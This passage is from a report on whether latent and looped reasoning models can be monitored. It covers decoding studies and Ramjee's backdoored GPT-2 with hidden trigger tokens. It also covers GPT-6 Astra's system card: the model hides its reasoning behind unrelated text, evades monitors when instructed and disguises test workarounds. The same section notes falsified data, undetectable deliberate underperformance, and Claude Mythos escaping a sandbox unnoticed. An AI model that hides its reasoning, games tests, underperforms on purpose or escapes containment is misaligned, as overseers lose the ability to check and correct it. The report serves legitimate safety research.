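They also trained models that could answer at once, after written steps or after continuous thoughts, so the training data was the same for all three methods. On the logic puzzles, continuous thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering at once. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8k, the largest gain from continuous thoughts was 5.9 points, and two of the four models did slightly worse with them. Written steps beat continuous thoughts on arithmetic by between 3.5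 and 29.3 points. Much of the advantage that earlier papers credited to latent reasoning therefore seems to come from training on worked solutions.

The separately trained models did change their answers on arithmetic when their latent thoughts were removed, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for steps in those thoughts. They took the ten most probable tokens at each thought and worked backwards from the correct answer. In the Carmen problem, 70 had to appear at the end, 30 and 40 before it, and the numbers that produce them earlier still or in the question. They found a complete correct solution for 65 to 93 per cent of right answers, depending on the model, and for 24 to 36 per cent of wrong ones. When they searched for five solutions from other problems, even the best match appeared only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so chance matches alone don't explain the results.

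This method needs an answer key, which a doctor with a real patient doesn't have. In their other method, a researcher guesses a step and tests the guess by changing the question. If the lens shows 33.3 in the dosing example, she might guess that the model applied the formula without the 0.85 factor for women. If she then changes the patient's weight from 60 to 72 kg, a reading of 40 would show that the model omitted the factor, since the figure should be 34 with it.

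On 460 arithmetic problems, this method found a solution behind 93 per cent of the GPT-2 Coconut model's right answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and 67 per cent when it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it gets an answer wrong, and skipping steps may make mistakes more likely. They had to choose problems whose numbers were all different and each fitted into a single token, so the method might fail in practice on a figure such as 33.3.

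They don't claim that the models actually used the solutions they found, and they call the evidence from the backward search correlational.

### Readable without being used

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, draw a stronger conclusion from work on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They report that a linear map, little more than one matrix multiplication, can reconstruct textual reasoning steps from continuous thoughts. However, the map produces the hidden states that go with written steps, not the words themselves. It raised the similarity between the two kinds of state by 0.61 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that similarity may exist only because both come from the same question. When the researchers instead projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary, the top token was correct 38 per cent of the time.

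Their description of the thoughts as "faithful" encodings of the reasoning is hard to accept given their own interventions. Removing every thought changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Replacing the thoughts with those from another problem changed 2.5 per cent, whereas replacing written steps with another problem's changed 95 per cent. But small edits to the thoughts, aimed at the correct answer, changed up to 24.1 per cent, so the thoughts can affect the answer more than the removal result suggests.

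In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues argue that decoded patterns mean little without a comparison model. One of their comparison models had pauses in place of thoughts, like the one in Coconut's original tests. On GSM8k, the lens found expected intermediate results more often in the pause model than in CODI. Yet the pause model solved 26.4 per cent of the problems, while CODI solved 41.8 per cent. The pause model also depended less on the positions being decoded. Removing the pauses lowered its accuracy by 5 points, while removing CODI's thoughts lowered accuracy by 16.

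The pause model may have computed those results in parallel, so this comparison doesn't prove that decoded numbers are illusions. But it shows that the numbers alone are not enough to infer that a model is working through steps in order or that its answer depends on them. Aswal and colleagues recommend finding the parts of a state that affect the answer before trying to interpret them. Otherwise, they warn, a monitor in a field such as healthcare triage could watch the wrong features and miss the computation that causes harm.

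Some latent steps may pass this kind of test. *Inside the Loop* (2026) describes small looped models that follow a chain of links from one point to another. In a model that ran four layers eight times, the researchers could decode each stop on the route in turn, and the answer by layer 16. In a comparison model without repeated layers, they could decode only the starting point for the first 25 layers, then all the stops and the answer between layers 26 and 30. They also swapped in states from a different route partway through to see whether the looped model would finish that route instead. They conclude that the model uses its intermediate states. The task was artificial, and the researchers knew in advance what every step should be.

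### Huginn's loops and DiffusionGemma's drafts

Nobody trained Huginn to compress written solutions, so there is less reason to expect word-like steps in its hidden states. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, which it had to answer immediately. If Huginn worked step by step, 6 should have become a likely token before 7. In the 67 suitable problems it got right, the intermediate result and the final answer became more likely together in the early loops, with the final answer ahead. In most examples, the intermediate result moved ahead at about the sixth loop. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues left that question for later research.

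They also found that the results depended on which lens they used. At the end of the looped block, the ordinary logit lens returned words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse". When they passed the same state through Huginn's two closing layers before decoding it, they got 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary lens might have concluded that the state was unreadable.

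There may not have been much reasoning to find. Huginn got only 19 per cent of these simple sums right, and it never reached 5 per cent on GSM8k without written steps, even with 256 loops.

BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, the result of a 30-hour research sprint, reports a more encouraging result. While Huginn was adding 732 and 359, the third digit of its answer changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23, giving the correct total of 1,091. With only 16 loops, its answer would have been wrong. An observer can therefore see the model correct a draft answer, but not how it does so. The sprint included no patching.

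Even this gradual correction is unusual among looped models. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) decoded every loop of eight models. A third of Huginn's answer tokens were settled after one loop, and 90 per cent after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. In six of the other models, 76 to 89 per cent of tokens were settled in the first loop, and later loops mostly made the models more confident. Decoding those six loop by loop would usually show the same word each time.

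The most encouraging result comes from a much larger model, DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind with 26 billion parameters. It revises each block of text up to 48 times. Between drafts, it passes on the tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read these blends, but only 1.1 times if they can.

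To find out which figure was fairer, they removed every token with a probability below 3 per cent from each blend. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. This is better evidence than a lens reading, because the model evidently didn't need the removed tokens. In 800 conversations, more than 85 per cent of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text, meaning they were the word that ended up in that position or nearby, or a similar word. For this model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rule that a blend of tokens counts as readable seems justified.

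Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma's finished text as with Gemma 4's. But the finished text can omit a step that is visible only in the drafts. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In its drafts, the model wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold".

DiffusionGemma's blends stay close to words because they are made from the numbers that represent ordinary tokens, a restriction that Coconut's thoughts don't have. Engels and colleagues warn that a later model could be much harder to read if it had a different design or a lot of training that rewards only outcomes.

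### Detecting bad intentions and hidden hints

An overseer might not need to read the steps if a detector could flag the dangerous ones. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested this with MoralChain, a set of 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning generated by GPT-4o. Ramjee used Coconut-style training to make GPT-2 respond to two special tokens. An arming token was paired with immoral reasoning, and a release token let that reasoning affect the model's behavior.

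| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

When a prompt contained only the arming token, the model looked almost normal from the outside. Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with only the release token, then tested it on prompts with only the arming token and prompts with neither. The probe was 89.4 per cent accurate (chance was 50 per cent) on the first thought and 58.3 per cent accurate on the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something immoral early on and suppressing it later.

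A simpler explanation is that the probe detects traces of the arming token in the first thought, and that these traces fade by the sixth. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because in both comparisons only one group of prompts contains the token. A comparison with an equally rare but meaningless token would help to settle the question. The experiment does show that a latent model can carry a hidden condition that its outputs barely reveal. It is weaker evidence that a probe can detect bad intentions, especially ones that nobody planted.

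In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) returned to the hint test. The user suggested the correct answer, and a monitor had to tell whether this hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers compared models that answered at once, wrote their steps or used continuous thoughts, all built from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. Some hardly responded to hints, so the researchers fine-tuned all the models to do so.

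The most consistently good monitor was a probe that read the model's hidden states as the model answered. These are the probe's scores on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| How the model reasons | New arithmetic problems | New questions about social situations |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.87 | 0.74 |
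| SIM-CoT | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. In arithmetic, the written steps revealed the hint's influence because they led to a different number from the model's answer. The answer contradicted the last step in 79 per cent of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4 per cent of other cases. The text helped much less on everyday questions, because a model can write plausible support for almost any option.

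SIM-CoT did worst on the social questions, despite its stricter training. On everyday questions, the decoder that comes with that training produced little except variations on a phrase beginning with "People". The stricter training may have made SIM-CoT's arithmetic easier to read, but not its other reasoning.

The conclusion about access is reasonable for a developer who can train a probe on labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. But an ordinary language model with no such training scored 0.87 on the new arithmetic problems just by reading the written steps and the answer. An outsider can't simply give a continuous thought to another model and ask whether anything looks wrong.

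### Whether latent reasoning could be easier to read

Some people expect latent reasoning to be easier to interpret than text. They argue that chains of thought won't stay readable anyway, because further training may turn them into a private shorthand whose meaning is spread over many interacting tokens. A continuous thought packs a whole step into one state, so a good decoder would have a single object to translate. Latent steps also look nothing like the model's outputs, so training that rewards certain kinds of output may distort them less.

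In Carmen's puzzles, each state could correspond to one step, with 30 in one state and 40 in another. But this correspondence broke down in Liang and Pan's longer problems, and it also depended on the divisor. When they divided by 50, some steps discarded information. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders, so the model could drop much of what came before. With a prime divisor, multiplying by anything other than zero keeps all the information. Accuracy then fell and the readable steps largely disappeared, which suggests that, in this model at least, steps were easiest to read when little information had to be carried forward.

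The models are also very small. Most of the continuous-thought models in these studies have about a billion parameters, and GPT-2 has even fewer. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of answers with a verified solution fell by up to 49 points, although CODI's share changed by no more than 8. They add that their good results may come from training on written solutions, and that a model that learned latent reasoning from the start might be less likely to use word-like states. DiffusionGemma is much larger, but its design keeps its intermediate states close to words.

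So the argument isn't absurd, but it requires a decoder that can handle far richer states than these and identify both what a state contains and what the model used.

### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes one attempt at such a decoder, which uses two language models. The verbaliser turns a hidden state into a description in ordinary words. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state:

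hidden state → description → rebuilt state

Training rewards the describer and the reconstructor when the rebuilt state is close to the original. A vague description gives the reconstructor little information, so the descriptions should become more informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the descriptions showed it planning to end the rhyme with "rabbit" before it reached that word. A probe would have required someone to decide in advance to look for rhymes, and the logit lens would have returned a list of words for a specialist to interpret.

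The accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describes the results as "plausible interpretations of model internals" and reports using them to audit models. "Plausible" is the right word because the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can rebuild the state, so a description could contain a false detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction. The reader would then have a fluent paragraph that might not be faithful, a familiar problem with chains of thought. Patching could help here too, by testing whether a state described as "planning to say rabbit" actually leads to "rabbit".

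Anthropic says it has already used the method to understand what Claude is thinking and to improve the model's safety. The method needs access to a model's hidden states, which Anthropic has for its own models. A hospital that buys a latent model would normally have much less access.

### When the answer is wrong

A doctor can manage without the steps if the model gives her the correct dose, but she needs them when the dose is wrong, which is when decoding works least well.

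Suppose a latent model makes 1,000 dosing recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong. Suppose also that a decoder finds a complete set of steps behind 90 per cent of the right answers and 35 per cent of the wrong ones. These figures are invented but not far from the better results on arithmetic.

| | Steps found | No steps found |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 810 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations | 35 | 65 |

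The decoder can help flag recommendations that are more likely to be wrong. About 42 per cent of those without steps are wrong, compared with 4 per cent of those with steps, so the hospital could send the 155 without steps to a pharmacist. But the pharmacist would have no steps to read in any of those cases, which include 65 of the 100 errors, and would have to redo each calculation. A model that writes out its working gives her something to check every time, even if the working is sometimes unfaithful.

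For the 35 errors with steps, decoding could either reveal the mistake or hide it. If the decoder shows 33.3 and no factor of 0.85, the doctor can spot the omission. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the correct solution among the likely tokens behind 24 to 36 per cent of wrong answers, where the model represented an incorrect solution more strongly. A decoder that looks for the textbook calculation might therefore find 28.3 among the ten most probable tokens and falsely reassure the doctor that the model had applied the factor for women, when it had based the wrong dose on 33.3.

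## GPT-6 Astra: a widely used model that writes down less

Few people outside research used Coconut or Huginn, but GPT-6 Astra is a commercial product. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported that all paying subscribers would have it within days. Astra still writes a chain of thought in ordinary tokens, but its chains are shorter than those of earlier OpenAI models. It can also solve much harder problems than those models could without writing any steps.

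### The report and the reply

Earlier that week, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, the looping of layers that Huginn is built on. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to piece together July's Hugging Face incident.

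Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as wanting to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He made the comparison mentioned earlier, that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that monitoring might get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

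Some of the reporting was confused. Kahn wrote that a looped transformer puts only its final answer into natural language, which isn't true of Huginn or Astra. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that a model may need fewer written steps if it loops more, but also if it is larger.

Still, the reply is hard to check because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth and Pachocki put off describing Astra's architecture in detail. It also isn't clear whether his figure accounts for loops that share their saved states, which can extend the hidden chain from word to word.

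Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Even an accurate statement about Astra's depth doesn't address that concern.

### Half an hour of mathematics without written steps

Much better evidence came from Astra's system card, the document on abilities and risks that OpenAI published with the model. It says Astra shows a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

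The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before release and contributed its results to the card. On competition mathematics, it put Astra's no-CoT time horizon at 30.9 minutes of human working time, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI saw the same change in its own tests. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than its predecessors, including some where it had to give a number immediately and so couldn't do the working in its answer or in a tool. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch reasoning off completely, so the horizon measures what Astra can do without writing down its steps, which may be much more than it does that way in normal use.

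The UK institute cautions that some of the problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data, in which case the 30.9 minutes partly reflects memorization. Testing time was short, and the institute couldn't complete tests in which Astra works as an agent, taking actions over many steps. It also didn't test whether Astra evades monitors, and it makes no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

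UK AISI returned to the subject on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the new estimates of how long a strong competition student would need as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models tested before it. The exact number for Astra is not settled, and the independent estimate described earlier ran from 15 to 40 minutes, but even 15 minutes is well above the figures for earlier models.

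The dosing calculation takes a person a minute or two, so the difference between Sol and Astra hardly matters for it. The difference matters more for tasks that used to be too long for a model to do without writing down its steps. However, a half-hour competition problem is a poor guide to half an hour of clinical judgement, because much of that time may go into reading the patient's notes.

### Control over the chain of thought

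In March 2026, six months before Astra, OpenAI published a study titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. It introduced a test of CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark question with such an instruction, for example to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words.

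The researchers tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't keep a harmless word out of its reasoning when asked probably can't keep a harmful plan out either. But the researchers said they didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and described the test as an early warning.

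Scores rose sharply with Astra. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and Astra in 60.9 per cent. The UK institute's own test gave higher figures, 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol. The institute also found that Astra's control weakens considerably over longer stretches of reasoning, and by December it was reporting that even recent models struggle to sustain it for tens of thousands of words.

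Two examples from the system card show why controlling style differs from controlling content. In one, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a problem about decaying particles. Astra did so from the first word ("SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY"), and a physicist could still follow and check every step.

In the other, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the question anyway. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by a window, and contained nothing about how it reached its answer, which was correct.

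That was possible only because Astra could recall the name without working anything out. OpenAI reports that control over the written text and ability without written steps rose together, which makes sense if a model that no longer needs the text can write whatever it is told to. That control is much less useful for a problem the model can't solve without writing out its steps.

None of these instructions asked Astra to hide anything harmful. OpenAI tested that separately and found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to.

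### Ordinary use

Because most users never tell a model to disguise its reasoning, OpenAI also ran its monitorability evaluations without asking Astra to conceal anything. These evaluations involve hints, restricted solution paths and checkable outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor, and OpenAI again scored it with g-mean².

The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol for most chain lengths when it could read only the chain of thought, though the gap narrowed as chains got longer. It did better with Astra when it saw only actions and outputs, but generally worse when it saw everything, so the gain from actions and outputs didn't make up for what was missing from the chain of thought.

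Brevity explains most of the decline. Astra wrote shorter chains and more often left them empty or nearly so. OpenAI compared chains of equal length to see what else had changed:

| Test | Monitor reading only the chain of thought, at longer equal lengths |
|---|---|
| Health questions: missing evidence | Gap largely closes |
| Covert sabotage (SHADE-Arena) | Gap largely closes |
| Impossible coding tasks | Gap largely closes |
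| Health questions: patient opinion | Astra still lower |
| Destructive actions | Astra still lower |

The two health tests gave different results, so Astra did not simply become less transparent about health. In the missing-evidence test, Astra's chains were as informative as Sol's, even at short lengths, once OpenAI excluded the empty ones.

The patient-opinion test is more troubling. Judging by its name, it adds a patient's own opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the model's chain of thought gives reasons that seem independent of it, as with the professor's hint. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. A doctor who reads only the answer might therefore learn more about the opinion's influence from Astra than from Sol, while a monitor that reads only the reasoning learns less.

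Astra's wording also made it harder to monitor than Sol, even when both wrote short chains of thought of equal length. In the impossible coding tasks, a model can pass only by getting around a restriction. Sol tended to write openly that it was doing so, whereas Astra often described the same workaround as a normal way of dividing up code. OpenAI says this is consistent with more "motivated reasoning", but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

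Comparing chains of equal length helps to find the cause of the decline, but users choose Astra's level of reasoning effort rather than the length of its chains. At medium effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test. An overseer who switched from Sol to Astra at the same setting would have less to read, however informative Astra's longer chains may be.

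The higher scores from actions alone also overstate the improvement. Some of it is real, because Astra's answers disclosed more of what had influenced them, but some came from flaws in the tests. In the sabotage test, Astra scored better largely because it was worse at hiding what it had done, though OpenAI notes that it showed no less intention to hide it.

Astra's written reasoning is also harder to read than Sol's. The UK institute found that it is more compressed and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. A reader can generally still follow it, and some of the unclear phrases would probably make sense in context. The institute tested this only on single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in a long task.

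### Capability, architecture or training

OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody intended this (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains of thought. Looped layers are not among them. The first reason is that a modern model's reasoning is mixed up with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the chain of thought, so that a model has no incentive to hide anything there, but it has to supervise many of these other activities, and the boundary between what it supervises and what it leaves alone is no longer clear. The second is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. The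 third is that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models smarter without any written steps.

Two months later, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues published OpenAI's study of these influences, which covered pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and training on text written by other models. They measured the effects on the two abilities described above. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved what models can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase models' control over the reasoning they do write.

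The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token, in bits)

The surprise at a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4.

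Perplexity and unwritten reasoning are plausibly linked, because a model that predicts the answer to a problem shown without working has to do some of the working inside a forward pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post from 5 December, presents evidence from several sources for a strong correlation and asks all frontier companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. A correlation between models can't fully separate the effect of better prediction from the effects of the extra size, depth and data that usually come with it. But if the link is causal, monitorability declines whenever companies improve their models in the ordinary way, by making them better at prediction.

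Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is also less monitorable than the previous version, according to 凤凰网科技. This is consistent with an industry-wide cause, but it is less clear that such a cause explains a jump from 6 minutes to 40.

Architecture is the obvious candidate for the rest. The section on serial depth mentioned a rough relationship in which a doubling of the no-CoT time horizon went with 1.3 times as many layers. The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is a factor of 8.6, or about 3.1 doublings, so Astra would need about 2.3 times as many layers as Sol (1.3 to the power of 3.1) if depth explained everything, and more if the extra layers were repeats. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 and gave no figure for Sol, so his statement doesn't rule this out. But the relationship is too rough to justify much confidence in the 2.3 figure.

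OpenAI was more careful about architecture in its documents than people were in the public argument. In the system card, the company says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability. It gives no such assurance about what Astra can do without written steps, and Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve that ability. Pachocki's September reply is most naturally read as saying that monitoring would have become harder even without looped layers, which leaves open whether they made it harder still.

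Training seems to account for much of the rise in control, though OpenAI can't yet explain how. Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, whereas in the March study, the score of a small open model trained on mathematics fell by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. So a company can follow the usual advice not to train the reasoning itself and still produce a model that controls its reasoning well.

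None of these explanations involves continuous thoughts. Astra still reasons in tokens, but its reasoning became much less visible because it can do more before it writes a token and because it writes fewer of them. A company could keep a promise never to replace written steps with hidden states and still see the same decline.

### What monitors still catch

OpenAI's monitoring system for Astra checks actions as well as reasoning, which helps a great deal because highly destructive actions are usually easy to recognize. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor built for that setting and given access to everything missed almost nothing. However, its designers cared little about false alarms, which would be a serious problem across millions of ordinary conversations.

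Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write less, and sometimes nothing. Monitors that also saw its actions still caught every case in that test.

Long reasoning also remains hard to hide. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it needs at least 1,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor with full access always detected when it was working on one covertly. This supports the argument that reasoning has to appear in the text once it is long enough, though the threshold is much higher for Astra than it was for Sol.

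A model's actions are least informative when the harm is doing a job badly. If a model does poor work on a safety evaluation, a monitor that sees only the work can't easily tell whether the model was unable to do better or deliberately held back. Written reasoning used to help distinguish the two. OpenAI says it would probably not reliably catch deliberate underperformance if Astra tried to conceal it.

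The UK institute's December results also count against relying on actions alone. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model, in 45 per cent of its attempts without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute concludes that monitoring is still useful where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

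OpenAI's main answer to the decline is that Astra is better behaved. According to the card, it is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found some support for this. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples at one high effort setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. Evaluators can count such suspicions only when a model writes them down, so they can tell less about why Astra behaved well when it writes less.

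Most Astra users can't read its chain of thought anyway, because OpenAI has hidden the raw text from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it look acceptable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their models on it. Outsiders get summaries, but up to 80 per cent of these were missing on long cybersecurity tasks in the UK institute's tests. The doctor in the dosing example would notice the missing 0.85 only if Astra wrote out the calculation and the summary or the answer repeated it.

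## Clinical decision support: can a doctor check advice without seeing the steps?

In the United States, software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device if a doctor can review the basis for each recommendation herself and the software meets three other conditions. If she can't review that basis, the software is a device, and its maker will usually need to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence about it.

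### The four conditions

Congress created this exemption in 2016, when it added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency's current reading of it is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
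2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

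The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Under the 2022 reading, software failed the third condition if it gave a specific treatment output, as JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains. A tool that recommends a single dose still fails that condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements.

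The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the FDA took the unusual step of making more than minor changes without asking for public comment.

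### The kidney-dose tool

The dosing tool from the first section meets the first three conditions fairly easily. It reads a finished creatinine result from the patient's record, whereas software that turned a laboratory machine's raw signal into that result would fail the first condition. It also uses ordinary medical information and advises a doctor. "Give the reduced dose" is a single recommendation, but only one option is appropriate if the drug's approved label specifies a reduced dose below 30 mL/min. The FDA's examples of exempt software also include tools that recommend how to use a drug in line with its label.

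That leaves the fourth condition. To meet it, the FDA recommends that a maker give the doctor:

- the purpose of the software and the users and patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of any clinical studies
- relevant facts about this patient, including any missing or unexpected data

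Most of this is about the software in general. The FDA adds that a professional will find a recommendation easier to understand if she can see how the logic applied to her patient, for example how the patient's data matched a guideline's criteria. The agency doesn't require a record of the computation, and makers may use another approach if it allows independent review.

The FDA hasn't ruled on the four versions of the tool below, so the last column is only a reading of its guidance.

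| Version of the tool | What the doctor can review | Fourth condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program that applies the formula | Inputs, formula, result and the label's cutoff | Probably met |
| Language model that writes its steps | The working for this patient | Met only if the maker also documents data and testing |
| Latent model that gives only a dose | The recommendation | Not met |
| Latent model with inputs, label and test results attached | Everything except how the model got from the inputs to the dose | Arguable |

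Written steps are therefore not enough. A doctor could spot the missing 0.85 in a chain of thought, but she would still need to know whether anyone had tested the model on patients like hers. A company that builds its tool on another company's language model may not know what data that model was trained on.

The last version in the table is the hardest to classify. One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a woman's records after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. The maker explains the software's purpose and says it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software still fails the FDA's test because the doctor can't tell which information from the record it considered, lacks details about the data used for development and testing, and doesn't know which variables most influenced the recommendations.

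The maker of a latent dosing model could address the first two problems with better documentation. For the third, the maker could change one input at a time and show the doctor how the dose responds. If the model had dropped the 0.85, changing the patient's sex would not change the dose, as in the tester's check from the first section, and a doctor who knew that sex should matter could notice.

The guidance doesn't require the stated basis to match the computation behind the advice, so a maker could attach the Cockcroft-Gault formula to a latent model that never used it. This would still help in the dosing case, because the doctor could apply the formula, get 28.3 and see that "standard dose" doesn't follow. To review the advice independently, she needs an argument she can check against the facts, which can come from sources other than a faithful record of the model's reasoning. But this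 works only where there is a formula to attach, and she still has to do the calculation herself.

Written steps don't help a doctor who has no time to read them, even if they are perfect. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth condition, so the same tool could be exempt in a clinic but count as a device in an emergency department. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when people have to act urgently.

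### Failing the condition doesn't ban the tool

Software that doesn't meet one of the conditions can still be sold as a regulated device. The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

UpDoc, an app similar to the kidney-dose tool, has already taken this route. It gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions about their insulin, following a treatment plan that their healthcare provider specifies, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The agency cleared it in December 2025 and lists it as a drug dose calculator in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. UpDoc couldn't have used the exemption however well it explained its instructions, because its users are patients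 and the third condition covers only advice to professionals.

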